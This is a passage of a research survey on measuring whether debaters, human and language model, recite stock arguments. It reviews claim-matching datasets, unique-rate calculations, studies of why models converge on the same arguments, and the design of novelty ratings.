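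Implicit mentions of a claim are nearly impossible to find by counting shared word sequences. One speaker implied that compulsory voting is undemocratic by saying that people have a right not to vote and that nobody should penalize them for it. The speaker's words share no two consecutive words with the claim "Compulsory voting is undemocratic". Even the guidelines' example of an explicit mention, "it is undemocratic to force everyone to vote", shares only the sequence "is undemocratic" with the claim.

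A mention of a known claim, like a match with a key point, shows only that the claim is present. The debater may still support it in a new way.

### How often experts make known claims

Lavee and colleagues counted a claim as mentioned if most annotators marked it as explicit or implicit. Of the 4,882 speech–claim pairs, 34.7% were mentions but only 5.6% were explicit mentions, so about five in six mentions were implicit. Speeches averaged 4.2 mentions, and 87.3% had at least one. The search had found no claims for 6.5% of the speeches, so only about 6% had claims to match but no mentions.

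The individual labels are less certain than these averages. The average kappa between annotators was 0.44, although at least five of the seven agreed on 82.5% of the labels. Lavee and colleagues also mixed in test claims with known answers, including some from unrelated motions, and the annotators got 7.8% of them wrong.

Mirkin, Moshkowich and colleagues (2018), in *Listening Comprehension over Argumentative Content*, had done a similar study with short lists of arguments from Debatabase. Fourteen experienced debaters recorded 200 speeches on 50 motions, half for and half against. Those who spoke for a motion had 10 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up online. Another debater then listened to each of these speeches and recorded a reply. Five annotators listened to every speech and marked which of the listed arguments it made. The lists had an average of 4.4 arguments.

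The results were close to those for claims from the news. The speakers made 40.3% of the listed arguments, and 86.5% of the speeches contained at least one. But the average speech contained only 1.8 known arguments, compared with 4.2 in the later study, mostly because there were fewer to look for. The number of known claims in a speech depends heavily on the length of the list, so a researcher can compare two debaters only by searching for the same number of claims in each speech.

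The wording of a listed argument also affects the count. One Debatabase argument was that gambling is associated with other forms of addiction and harmful behaviour. When a speaker talked only about addiction, two annotators accepted this as a mention of the argument and three rejected it. Splitting such arguments into separate claims before the search would avoid this problem.

Mirkin and colleagues also had annotators read transcripts of 40 speeches instead of listening to them. The labels matched those from listening for 87% of the pairs, and annotator agreement was slightly higher. The human baseline should therefore be usable with debates between language models, which usually exist only as text.

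### Arguments that fit many motions

Some of the stock arguments experts use are not specific to any one motion. Bilu and colleagues sorted these into 37 classes. Each class has a theme, two claims that take opposite sides on it, and a set of motions for which both claims are plausible. In the black-market class, one claim is that prohibiting a product makes it less available and so less harmful, and the other is that prohibition is counterproductive and only increases demand. Other classes concern privacy, tradition, animal rights and clean energy.

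Two annotators wrote about 60 classes after looking at 100 motions, and the researchers reduced these to 37. Every class had to fit at least three motions that were not too similar to one another. The annotators then assigned the classes to the original 100 motions and to 589 new ones. Of all 689 motions, 87% fitted at least one class, and the average motion fitted about two. Among the new motions the figure was 85%, so the classes also applied to motions that had not inspired them.

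Class sizes varied widely. The black-market class fitted 35 motions and the class on self-determination only three. Three classes were much more general than the rest:

- "Conservatism" sets the claim that the current system works and change is risky against the claim that it is time to try something new. It fitted 211 motions.
- "Fixable" sets the claim that something has problems but is worth keeping against the claim that it should go. It fitted 207 motions.
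- "Framework" sets the claim that something works efficiently against the claim that it fails to achieve its goals.

To test whether debaters make these arguments, Bilu and colleagues took the 184 speeches from Mirkin and colleagues' collection whose motions belonged to at least one class. Annotators judged 400 pairs, each containing a speech and a claim on the speaker's side. They found the claim in 66% of the pairs, and at least one claim in 87% of the speeches. Claims were mentioned explicitly in only 5% of the pairs and 10% of the speeches. The annotators marked claims for the opposite side as mentioned only 5% of the time, so they were not simply accepting any claim on the right topic.

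Excluding the three general classes lowered the share of pairs with a mention from 66% to 39%, and the share of speeches with at least one from 87% to 62%. Almost anyone who opposes abolishing something implies that it works well enough, so treating this as evidence of recitation would make nearly every debater appear to be reciting. A researcher should therefore report results with and without the most general claims, as Bilu and colleagues did.

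#### A list written without seeing the motions

In *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019), Orbach, Bilu and colleagues took a similar approach with single claims. An experienced debater who had not seen the motions wrote claims that come up in many debates, each with a reply. The researchers edited these and added some opposite claims, for a total of 55. Many have blanks for the action and topic. In a debate about football, for example, one becomes "introducing goal line technology will encourage better choices". Project Debater used a more elaborate version of this system in its live debate against the champion debater Harish Natarajan.

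Annotators checked Mirkin and colleagues' 200 speeches for the listed claims relevant to each motion, an average of 16.2 per speech. The speakers made 41% of them, 7% explicitly and 34% implicitly. Every speech contained at least one, and the average was 6.7. The list's author had never seen the motions, yet the debaters were about as likely to make her claims as the ones Debatabase lists for each specific motion. However, agreement between annotators was lower than in the other studies (kappa = 0.37), and some of the claims are so broad that they mean little. A few, such as "Introducing goal line technology will harm others", could apply to all 50 motions in some form.

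#### Why a list for one motion misses this reuse

Both studies used the same speeches, so comparing their results shows what a list written for one motion can miss. Annotators found none of the Debatabase arguments in 27 of the 200 speeches, but all 27 contained at least one all-purpose claim. An expert listing key points about the organ trade will naturally concentrate on organs, donors and patients, and may leave out arguments that apply equally well to drugs or gambling.

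Motion-specific lists can also hide repetition when they do include an all-purpose argument. Suppose a model uses the black-market argument in debates on organs, pornography and gambling. The argument might match a different key point on each motion's list, and the scores would not show that the model had used one argument three times. A researcher can find the repetition by searching all the model's debates for the same general claims.

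The claims on the general list need careful wording, because a claim can be narrower than the argument it stands for. The invented speech says that under a ban, criminals run the kidney trade and answer to no one. This is clearly the black-market argument, but it doesn't say that prohibition increases demand, so an annotator might reject the claim Bilu and colleagues used. Adding a claim about criminals and another about unsafe products would cover more of the ways debaters make the argument.

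A program can help choose which classes to look for on a new motion. Bilu and colleagues combined several classifiers that used the motion's action, its topic or both. For the half of the motions with the highest scores, the top prediction was correct 86% of the time, or 75% without the three general classes. Always predicting the most common class would have been correct for 30% of motions, or 12% without the general classes.

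### Using the results as a human baseline

| Known claims | Claims checked per speech | Pairs with a mention | Pairs with an explicit mention | Speeches with at least one mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debatabase arguments (Mirkin and colleagues) | 4.4 | 40.3% | Not labelled | 86.5% |
| Claims from news (Lavee and colleagues) | 12.2 | 34.7% | 5.6% | 87.3% |
| Classes of recurring argument (Bilu and colleagues) | 2.2 | 66% | 5% | 87% |
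| The same, without the three general classes | Not reported | 39% | Not reported | 62% |
| All-purpose claims (Orbach and colleagues) | 16.2 | 41% | 7% | 100% |

Expert debaters clearly make known claims routinely, so a model that makes them just as often is no more conventional than they are. The figures do not show how often the experts were reciting, because nobody recorded whether they remembered a claim or worked it out in the 10 minutes they had.

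The table also shows that a search for shared wording would find little. Explicit mentions made up 5% to 7% of the pairs in all three studies that labelled them, and even these often use different words. A researcher who relied on n-grams would conclude that these experts hardly ever used stock claims.

The speeches in a comparison should be of similar length. The experts spoke for about four minutes, so a model that has only four or five sentences per turn will make fewer known claims in each turn, even if it recites everything. The researcher could combine all of a model's turns in a debate before comparing them with a human speech. *Out of the Echo Chamber* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2020) provides human speeches on many other motions, with 3,685 speeches on 460 motions in total. Its labels show which speech answers which, but not which known claims each speech makes.

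### Why the older matchers did badly

The programs in these studies were much worse than people at finding the claims. Mirkin and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its words' embeddings, giving more weight to rare words. Their program counted an argument as mentioned if its cosine similarity to the closest sentence was above a threshold. It was right 64.6% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 39.8% of the time, so always answering "no" would have been right 60.2% of the time, less than five percentage points below the program.

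The program did better with Debatabase's full explanation of an argument, which averages six sentences, than with the one-sentence title alone, where accuracy fell to 55.8%. A reference collection for reverse search should therefore keep the explanations as well as the short claims.

Lavee and colleagues used a more complicated method. Their program discarded sentences with a low cosine similarity to the claim, then scored the rest on three measures:

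- the share of the claim's concepts, identified by their Wikipedia titles, that also appear in the sentence
- the similarity of the pairs of words that are grammatically connected in each text
- the similarity of the Wikipedia articles to which each text is related

The program combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. The result for a claim was the average over the one, three or five best sentences. On the half of the data used for development, the AUC was a little above 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Two classifiers trained on the labels, a neural network and a logistic regression, did no better than 0.57.

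Comparing a claim with one sentence at a time is a poor way to find implicit mentions. In a speech against ending cheerleading, the speaker said that the only clear moral system is one that values individual preference. Orbach and colleagues say this sentence implies the claim that ending cheerleading limits personal choice, but note that a program would struggle to make the connection without the surrounding context.

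#### A matcher that never reads the speech

In Orbach and colleagues' study, a method that ignored the speeches surprisingly outperformed both a method based on sentence embeddings and a BERT model trained on labelled pairs of claims and sentences. It scored each all-purpose claim by how often debaters had made it in debates on other motions. Its F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the sentence-embedding method.

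Such a method would be useless for detecting recitation despite its good score. Among the fifth of the pairs it rated most likely to be mentions, 83% were correct, but 77% of them involved the same five claims. It would give two debaters on the same side of a motion identical results, even if one recited a stock case and the other invented everything. Any new matcher should therefore beat this baseline, and the researcher should check that it can distinguish between speeches on the same side of the same motion.

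### Repeating the task with language models

These matchers are years out of date, and their scores are weak evidence of what current language models could do. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested language models on finding known claims in whole debate speeches. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 argumentation tasks, including key-point matching, but not this one. It is also missing from the 105 tasks in *ArgInstruct* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2025). *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) gives language models 631 speeches from the Project Debater research, but asks them to judge the quality of each speech.

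The closest recent work uses online comments, which are much shorter than debate speeches. *LLMs for Argument Mining* (Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on tasks that involved finding listed arguments in more than 2,000 comments on six polarizing topics, and reported strong performance overall. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), GPT-4o searched chatroom comments about AI in healthcare for arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases. But the prompt asked only for arguments that a comment explicitly mentioned, so with debate speeches it could miss most of the claims that human annotators found.

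A researcher could repeat the task fairly easily because the speeches, claims and labels are public. The model would receive a whole speech, the list of claims and the guidelines on explicit and implicit mentions. For each mention it found, it would have to quote the supporting passage so that a person could check its decisions quickly.

The main risk is probably that a capable model will find too many implicit mentions, since an ingenious reader can connect almost any argument for a motion to a general claim on the same side. Testing the model on claims from unrelated motions would reveal only the crudest errors. A better test would add plausible claims on the speaker's side that people agree the speech doesn't make. It should also include newly recorded speeches, because the published labels may be in a current model's training data.

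## Comparing a debater's arguments with those of other writers

A researcher without a suitable list or archive can compare debaters with one another instead. The researcher collects speeches or essays on one motion from several people and several models, decides which arguments overlap, and counts how often each debater makes an argument that nobody else makes. The people in the group provide the human baseline. But this method measures how common an argument is, which is only indirect evidence of recitation, since debaters can think of obvious arguments independently and recite obscure ones.

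### Collecting essays and labelling overlaps

Kim and colleagues used this method to compare essays by people with essays by five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7. The questions came from 195 *New York Times* debates and 61 *Boston Review* forums. About half of the *Times* questions had two clear sides, and the rest were open-ended, such as what makes astrology appealing. The researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change within a year, since the models wrote much later than most of the people did.

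The models wrote under three conditions:

- With the question only, each model answered several times, in separate requests.
- With a request for diversity, each model wrote a whole set of essays at once and had to vary their positions and arguments as much as possible.
- With a guided position, each model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized background, and wrote an essay from that writer's point of view.

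Gemini 3 Flash then extracted one main argument and a list of sub-arguments from every essay. One of the researchers checked the arguments extracted from 30 human essays and found that all of them were in the text and no important ones were missing.

Gemini 3 Flash also compared the arguments in pairs and gave each pair one of four labels. The table has an invented example for each label, paired with the argument that a legal market in organs would save patients on the waiting list.

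| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same position and same essential claim | If people could sell kidneys, fewer patients would die waiting for one. |
| Strong overlap | Same core claim, but one argument adds something | A legal market would save patients on the waiting list and reduce spending on dialysis. |
| Weak overlap | Same stance, but a different central reason | People should be free to sell their organs because they own their bodies. |
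| Different | No shared stance | A legal market would exploit the poor. |

For sub-arguments, weak overlap means two arguments share a broad concern but make different points about it. This version suits debates better because all speakers on one side already share a stance.

Kim and colleagues count equivalent pairs and pairs with strong overlap as matches. To test the labels, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. They chose the same label for 72% of the pairs (kappa = 0.61) and made the same match decision for 90% (kappa = 0.80). Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each of them on 93% of the match decisions, so it was about as reliable as a person. It agreed less often on the exact label, matching one researcher's label for 69% of the pairs and the other's for 63%. The labels for sub-arguments are less certain because the test did not cover them.

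The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of speeches. Ten speeches with five argument units each produce 1,125 pairs of units from different speeches. In a sample of 30 debates, Kim and colleagues had 294,765 pairs of sub-arguments to label, at a cost of about $300.

### Calculating the unique rate

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. The share of unique arguments depends on the size of the group, since a larger group gives each argument more chances to find a match. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the share that would be unique, on average, in a random sample of m arguments. For a group of n arguments, this unique rate is:

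U(m) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

where pᵢ = C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here dᵢ is the number of arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If argument i is in the sample, the other m − 1 arguments come from the remaining n − 1. The numerator counts the choices that contain no match for argument i, so pᵢ is the probability that argument i is unique in the sample.

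Suppose a group contains six arguments for legalizing the organ trade. Three are versions of the waiting-list argument, two are based on the claim that people own their bodies, and one is about court awards. For any one of these arguments, there are C(5, 2) = 10 samples of three that include it.

- Each waiting-list argument has two matches, so C(3, 2) = 3 of the 10 choices avoid them, and p is 0.3.
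- Each argument about owning one's body has one match, so C(4, 2) = 6 choices avoid it, and p is 0.6.
- The court-award argument has no match, so p is 1.

U(3) = (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 1) ÷ 6 = 3.1 ÷ 6 = 0.52

A sample of six is the whole group, and only the court-award argument is unique in it, so the rate is 1/6, or 0.17. The arguments are the same at both sample sizes, so a unique rate of 0.52 for three people and 0.17 for six models would not be evidence that the people were more original. Kim and colleagues use the same sample size, m, for both groups when they compare people with models.

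A researcher can score one debater by averaging p over that debater's arguments only. Only matches between different speeches should count, as with Kim and colleagues' sub-arguments, so that a debater can't make a point look common by repeating it. Kim and colleagues also report a simpler score for individual models, the share of a model's sub-arguments that matched nothing from the other four models. It ranged from 1.6% for Gemini to 9.1% for Minimax when the models were given only the question.

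A debater can also get a high unique rate by making mistakes. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees, eight times per category. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were ones that no other model gave. Of 22 such answers sampled, 15 were valid. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. A person therefore needs to check unique arguments in the same way as arguments that match no key point.

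### Differences between people and models

People had much higher unique rates than models in every comparison that Kim and colleagues made with the question-only essays.

| Arguments compared | People | Models with the question only |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* (195 debates) | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* (61 forums) | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments, *New York Times* (16 debates) | 41.0% | 9.1% |
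| Sub-arguments, *Boston Review* (16 forums) | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One *Times* debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers also argued this. Others wrote about the need for better hand washing, advertisers who exploit social anxieties, or the religious meaning of purification. Across the *Times* debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one human main argument on the same question, but the models covered only a small part of the range of arguments people made.

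The figures for main arguments probably exaggerate how much more varied people are than models. Kim and colleagues counted only the most typical main argument from each model's several answers, leaving out the model's unusual answers, but they counted every human writer's argument. The *Times* also invited its contributors and the *Boston Review* commissioned its replies, and editors putting together a debate probably look for people who will say different things.

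Formal debates would lower the human figure further, because debaters must argue an assigned side. The *Times* contributors could choose their own, and writers on opposite sides can't share a main argument. The comparison of sub-arguments is closer to a formal debate because it covers only *Times* essays with the same main argument. But it still uses each model's most typical essay, and it includes only the 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models agreed on a main argument. Those questions may have unusually obvious answers.

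The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent sub-arguments count as matches, 94.9% of human sub-arguments and 60.6% of model sub-arguments in the *Times* debates are unique. The gap between people and models is about the same, at 34 percentage points instead of 32. A researcher can therefore use either rule to compare debaters, but a unique rate of 60% means little unless the report also states the rule.

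Kim and colleagues found that people's sub-arguments more often named a specific case, cause or remedy, while the models' more often used general principles, unnamed research or hedged recommendations. For example, one person supported a point about flood protection with Hurricane Sandy, and another proposed bicycle lanes with a physical barrier between cyclists and cars. This difference may explain part of the overlap, since two writers are more likely to make the same general point, such as that crime laboratories should be independent, than to choose the same specific example.

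General arguments can also serve both sides. In 26 debates, Kim and colleagues compared essays that took strong, opposite positions. Opposing model essays, written in response to requests for diversity, shared 12.7% of their sub-arguments on average, while opposing human essays shared 6.5%. On whether sports should allow doping, for example, one model essay argued that the current ban favours rich athletes who can afford to evade the tests, and another argued that lifting the ban would favour rich countries with better drugs. A researcher who compares debaters only with others on their own side would miss this reuse.

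### Asking models for different arguments

Asking the models for diversity made each model's main arguments much more varied. Between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of a model's main arguments were unique within its own set of essays, compared with 61.9% for the human writers of the same debates. But these rates only measure repetition within each set of essays. If all five models made the same five distinct arguments, each would have a unique rate of 100%, even though every argument would appear in all five sets.

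In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, each model's set of arguments included the claim that bringing technology workers into government was necessary to fix failing public services. None of the human contributors had made this argument. An argument can therefore be standard among models without being standard in the debate the question came from.

Kim and colleagues also counted how many of the distinct main arguments made by people the models found. In the *Times* debates, one model's diverse set covered between 50% and 55% of them, and all five sets together covered 73.9%. The models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. They tended to miss narrow proposals and arguments that depended on a writer's own perspective.

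The request also made the models' arguments less likely to match human ones. Depending on the model, between 47.6% and 60.3% of the main arguments in the diverse sets matched a human argument, compared with 77% when the models had only the question. The unmatched arguments were not necessarily new, because the average *Times* debate had about five human writers, who would not have made every existing argument.

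Parikh found that models asked for something unusual can still give the same few answers. When 44 models were asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Several debaters told to be original may likewise choose the same less common argument.

Even when given a human writer's position, the models produced a narrower range of supporting arguments than humans did. When all five models wrote from the same person's point of view, only 6.8% of their sub-arguments were unique. When one model wrote from several people's points of view, an average of 18.4% were unique, compared with 41.0% for humans. Assigning different characters to debaters may therefore change the tone of their speeches more than the arguments.

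### A check on recent forums

Models might converge because they memorized the published debates. The *Times* ended its series in 2018, so its essays have had time to enter training text. Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, which appeared between May 2025 and February 2026. The models had no access to web search. In these forums, 84.0% of people's main arguments were still unique, compared with 35.6% for models given only the question. When asked for diverse arguments, the models produced 53.8% of the human main arguments.

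The check is limited because some of the models may have seen the forums in training. All six forums came out after Gemini's training cutoff, but only one was clearly later than GPT-5.5's and only one was later than Claude Opus 4.7's. DeepSeek and Minimax don't disclose their models' cutoffs. Kim and colleagues accept that memorization may have affected the results for older debates.

The models' unique rate was also about twice as high in the six recent forums as across all 61, while the human rate was only slightly higher in the recent ones. Six forums are too few to rule out chance, but memorization of older forums could produce this pattern. Older texts could also have contained the same arguments as the recent forums.

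### Why models make the same arguments

Overlap alone doesn't explain why most models make the same argument. Some research on the extent of this convergence is also less convincing than Kim and colleagues' comparison. A well-known example is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which used embeddings to compare more than 70 models' answers to open-ended requests and reported that different models often gave strikingly similar answers.

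Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison had no human baseline. They also compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8, a level the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the earlier study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared wording and subject matter do not seem to explain all the similarity.

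#### Obvious arguments

Models may converge on an argument because it is the first one anybody would think of, and a human baseline can test this explanation. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and a range of models, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Parikh compared models' one-word answers with people's first responses in 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, but only 31% of people named it first.

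When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, models and people had the same top answer in just 5 of 14 categories. The comparison is rough because the people were American students from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. Still, obviousness to people can't fully explain the models' answers. It is even less likely to explain why, as *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports, half of 20,000 stories written by a model contained a lighthouse.

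#### Training text

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn shared preferences from the text they read in their original training. They started with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and trained it on about 1,000 examples of instructions and responses. The examples included 30 metaphors, none about the five topics tested later. The trained model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

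Fortier and colleagues then tried to change these preferences. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still preferred to compare it to a river. It adopted an implausible comparison only after training on five to seven copies. A single example of a comparison the model already favoured made that comparison much more common. These were small experiments with short metaphors, so the results may not hold for arguments.

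If the preferences come from training text, they do not simply reflect how often a word appears there. Parikh calculated that a model choosing among the observed answers in proportion to general word frequency would give the models' favourite answer 12% of the time on average, but the models actually gave it 63% of the time. An argument's frequency in a debate archive may likewise be a poor guide to whether models will converge on it.

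#### Later training

After the original training, developers train models to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. Parikh tested Olmo 3.1 32B at each stage. The share of its answers that matched the one other models gave most often rose from 23% to 54% after training on example responses, then changed little. Part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all. Of two DeepSeek models that share their original training, one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and the other did so in only 7.

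The examples that developers use can affect how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3. One version, trained on reasoning examples written by two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning at that stage. Another, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, had lost 38% at the same stage. It lost more later, and the two finished with similar diversity. If several developers train their models on text from the same earlier model, shared arguments might also come from that model rather than from human writing.

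Human ratings can favour conventional answers too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model trained on these ratings would learn to give typical responses. The paper also shows that some models produce more varied text than their target on some datasets, so a loss of variety is not inevitable.

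#### Evaluators that favour common arguments

Kim and colleagues tested whether automatic evaluators also prefer common arguments. Two were reward models, which predict human preferences and whose scores can be used to train language models. Two used a language model to pick the better response. The others were a language model that rated 15 aspects of argument quality and a reward model for creative writing.

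In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument appeared elsewhere in the same group with essays whose main argument was unique. They did this separately for human essays and for essays by models that had been asked for diversity. All six evaluators favoured the common arguments in most debates. The share of debates ranged from 59.3% (the creative-writing evaluator) to 74.7% (the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2) for human essays, and from 61.8% to 72.3% for model essays. Every result except the 59.3% was statistically significant.

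A preference for model writing can't explain the result, because the evaluators favoured common arguments in human essays too. Five of the six evaluators did prefer model writing, favouring the model's essay in at least 89% of debates where a person and a model made equivalent main arguments.

The test does not show that reward models caused the five models to converge. Essays with common arguments may have been better, which would fit Bar-Haim and colleagues' finding that arguments matching a key point received higher quality ratings. But a debater trained with a similar reward model could learn to prefer stock arguments, and an automatic judge with the same preference might then also give it the win.

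## Asking people and models to rate novelty

Researchers can also look for recitation by asking people how new a debater's arguments are, since a well-read person may recognize an argument that is missing from every list and archive the researchers have. People's answers depend heavily on what they have read and whether they can search for earlier sources. Language models can rate arguments much more cheaply, but in recent tests small changes to their instructions often reversed their judgments.

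### Designing a rating study

Researchers looking for recitation should ask raters to judge each argument separately, because a single score for a whole speech, like a single embedding, would blend the familiar arguments with the new ones.

The wording of the question matters too. "How original is this argument?" invites raters to reward an argument for being clever or well put. It is safer to ask what they have come across before:

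> The speaker says that once kidneys have a public price, a court will know how much to award a patient whose surgeon ruins one. Before today, had you come across this argument, in any wording? Choose "same claim and same reason", "same claim but a different reason" or "neither". If you had come across it, say where.

Here are invented answers from three people who each rated the whole speech.

| Argument unit | Office worker | University debater | Medical negligence lawyer |
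|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Same claim and reason | Same claim and reason | Same claim and reason |
| Own kidney | Neither | Same claim and reason | Same claim and reason |
| Clinic's deposit | Neither | Same claim, different reason | Neither |
| Criminals | Neither | Same claim and reason | Neither |
| Court award | Neither | Neither | Same claim and reason |

Four of the five arguments were new to the office worker, two to the lawyer and one to the debater. No argument was new to all three people, although none of them had come across the idea of a deposit before.

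A researcher can count an argument as known if any rater names a source that someone else can check. Averaging these answers would be a mistake, because an argument the lawyer can trace to an article, like the one about court awards, is known no matter how many other people have never heard of it. Under this rule, adding raters will turn up more known arguments, so speeches by people and by models need the same number of raters with the same backgrounds.

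Raters could instead compare two arguments and choose the more novel one. This is often easier than giving a score, but raters may choose a stock argument if both are stock. A researcher could also show raters a list of known arguments, so that differences in what they have read matter less. The task then becomes much like matching arguments to key points, and a stock argument missing from the list may still look new.

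### Originality scores in debates with people

The most relevant scores come from Belluzzo and colleagues, who set Llama 3.1 405B against experienced human debaters. Raters read anonymised versions of the six-turn debates and scored qualities such as clarity and originality from 0 to 100. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on originality.

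This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that models' arguments vary much less than people's, although the two seem to conflict. A rater who reads one debate can't tell that the model would make the same argument in the next ten. To notice the repetition, the rater would have to read several of the model's speeches on the same motion, or speeches by several models.

The model could also have matched the human debaters' originality score because the humans were reciting stock cases too. A rater who doesn't know the usual arguments about a motion may find a stock case original whoever presents it.

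Delivery could also affect the scores. Raters' own views tended to move toward the side they had picked as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. If a good overall impression also raises the originality score, a clear and confident speech could get credit for ordinary ideas. Asking raters where they have encountered an argument before is less prone to this bias.

### Unusual wording and creative writing

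In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared expert judgments with n-gram novelty. They recruited 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages that two open models had written from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* passages. A smaller follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 judgments of short expressions, mostly phrases between punctuation marks.

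For each expression, a writer said whether it made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context and whether it was novel, meaning "unusual, surprising, or original given the context of the text". Writers who called an expression novel had to explain why. Saakyan and colleagues counted an expression as creative if it met all three criteria. They measured its n-gram novelty by how improbable its words were, given the word sequences in the open models' training text.

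The odds that a writer would call an expression creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. But creative expressions were rare throughout the data, and even in the quarter with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of the judgments were that the expression was not creative. Unusual word sequences are therefore a real but weak sign of creativity. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

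In the open models' writing, expressions with more unusual wording were less likely to make sense in context. Human writing showed no such effect. A study that rewards debaters for unfamiliar word sequences could therefore favour models that write awkwardly.

#### How well the writers agreed

The writers' kappa of 0.78 for novelty is weak evidence that they found the same expressions novel. This version of kappa assumes that two raters would agree half the time by chance, so 0.78 means they agreed on about 89% of the expressions. But only 7% of the judgments were "novel", and two people who each marked 7% of the expressions at random would agree 87% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues had a good reason for using this version, since ordinary kappa can be misleading when one answer is rare.

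Novel arguments may be just as rare in debate speeches. A researcher should therefore report how often raters agreed on the arguments that at least one of them called new, as well as their agreement overall.

#### Language models as readers

Saakyan and colleagues also asked language models to find the novel expressions in each passage. GPT-5, given some examples, had an F1 score of about 41 out of 100, compared with 9.6 for phrases picked at random. A perfect score would have required matching every writer's personal judgments, so 41 is better than it sounds. Models were much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit the context, and GPT-5 scored 13.5 on that task.

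In a separate dataset, the number of novel expressions GPT-5 found also helped predict which of two passages expert writers preferred. It predicted their preferences slightly better than a measure based on n-grams.

#### Why fiction is a poor guide to argument

Saakyan and colleagues chose fiction partly because it doesn't have to be factually correct. But an argument for legalizing the organ trade needs factually correct premises. A claim that kidney sellers grow a replacement would be unusual and surprising, but it shouldn't count as a contribution to the debate because it is false.

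The writers also judged wording in the context of one passage. A reader following these instructions might well mark a stock argument as novel because it is phrased vividly, as when a debater calls the waiting list "a queue for the cemetery". The same reader might pass over the court-award argument because its wording is plain. A study of debate could deal with this by having someone rewrite every argument unit in neutral language before the raters see it.

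### Scoring novelty feature by feature

A debater can make a stock claim for a new reason, or support a new claim with a familiar example. *GENIE* (2026) presents a method that scores such features separately, relative to a stated population of other responses to the same prompt.

The developers tested it on stories. They asked a language model several times to list the features of creative writing, grouped the answers and settled on six features, including plot, setting and perspective. For each writing prompt, a model then wrote questions and assigned each one to a feature. Another model answered the questions for every story and judged how similar the answers were. For a question q and a population of m stories, the novelty of story d is the average dissimilarity between its answer and theirs:

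novelty(d, q) = (dissimilarity₁ + dissimilarity₂ + … + dissimilarityₘ) ÷ m

A feature's score is the average over its questions. The scores stay separate, so a story can be ordinary in plot and unusual in setting.

The same calculation would work for a debate. Suppose a speech answers the question "How would a legal market keep sellers safe?" by proposing the clinic's deposit, and the population has four other speeches. Two say that doctors would screen sellers, one says that clinics would pay for later care, and one says that the law would set a minimum price. If their dissimilarities to the deposit answer are 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 1, the speech scores 2.67 ÷ 4, or 0.67. On the question "Would sellers be safer?", all five speeches answer yes, so the score is 0. Together, the two scores show that the speech gives new support for a stock claim.

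#### Tests with edits and paraphrases

A measure of content should change when the content changes, but not when only the wording does. To test this, the developers took 100 stories and had a model make three alternative versions for each feature, such as the same story in a different setting. They also made three paraphrases of each story.

*GENIE* detected all six kinds of edit. For four of them, the edited feature's score also changed more than any other feature's score. The table gives the score changes, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), for *GENIE* and two measures that each give a single score.

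| Change to the story | *GENIE* | Embedding distance | N-gram measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
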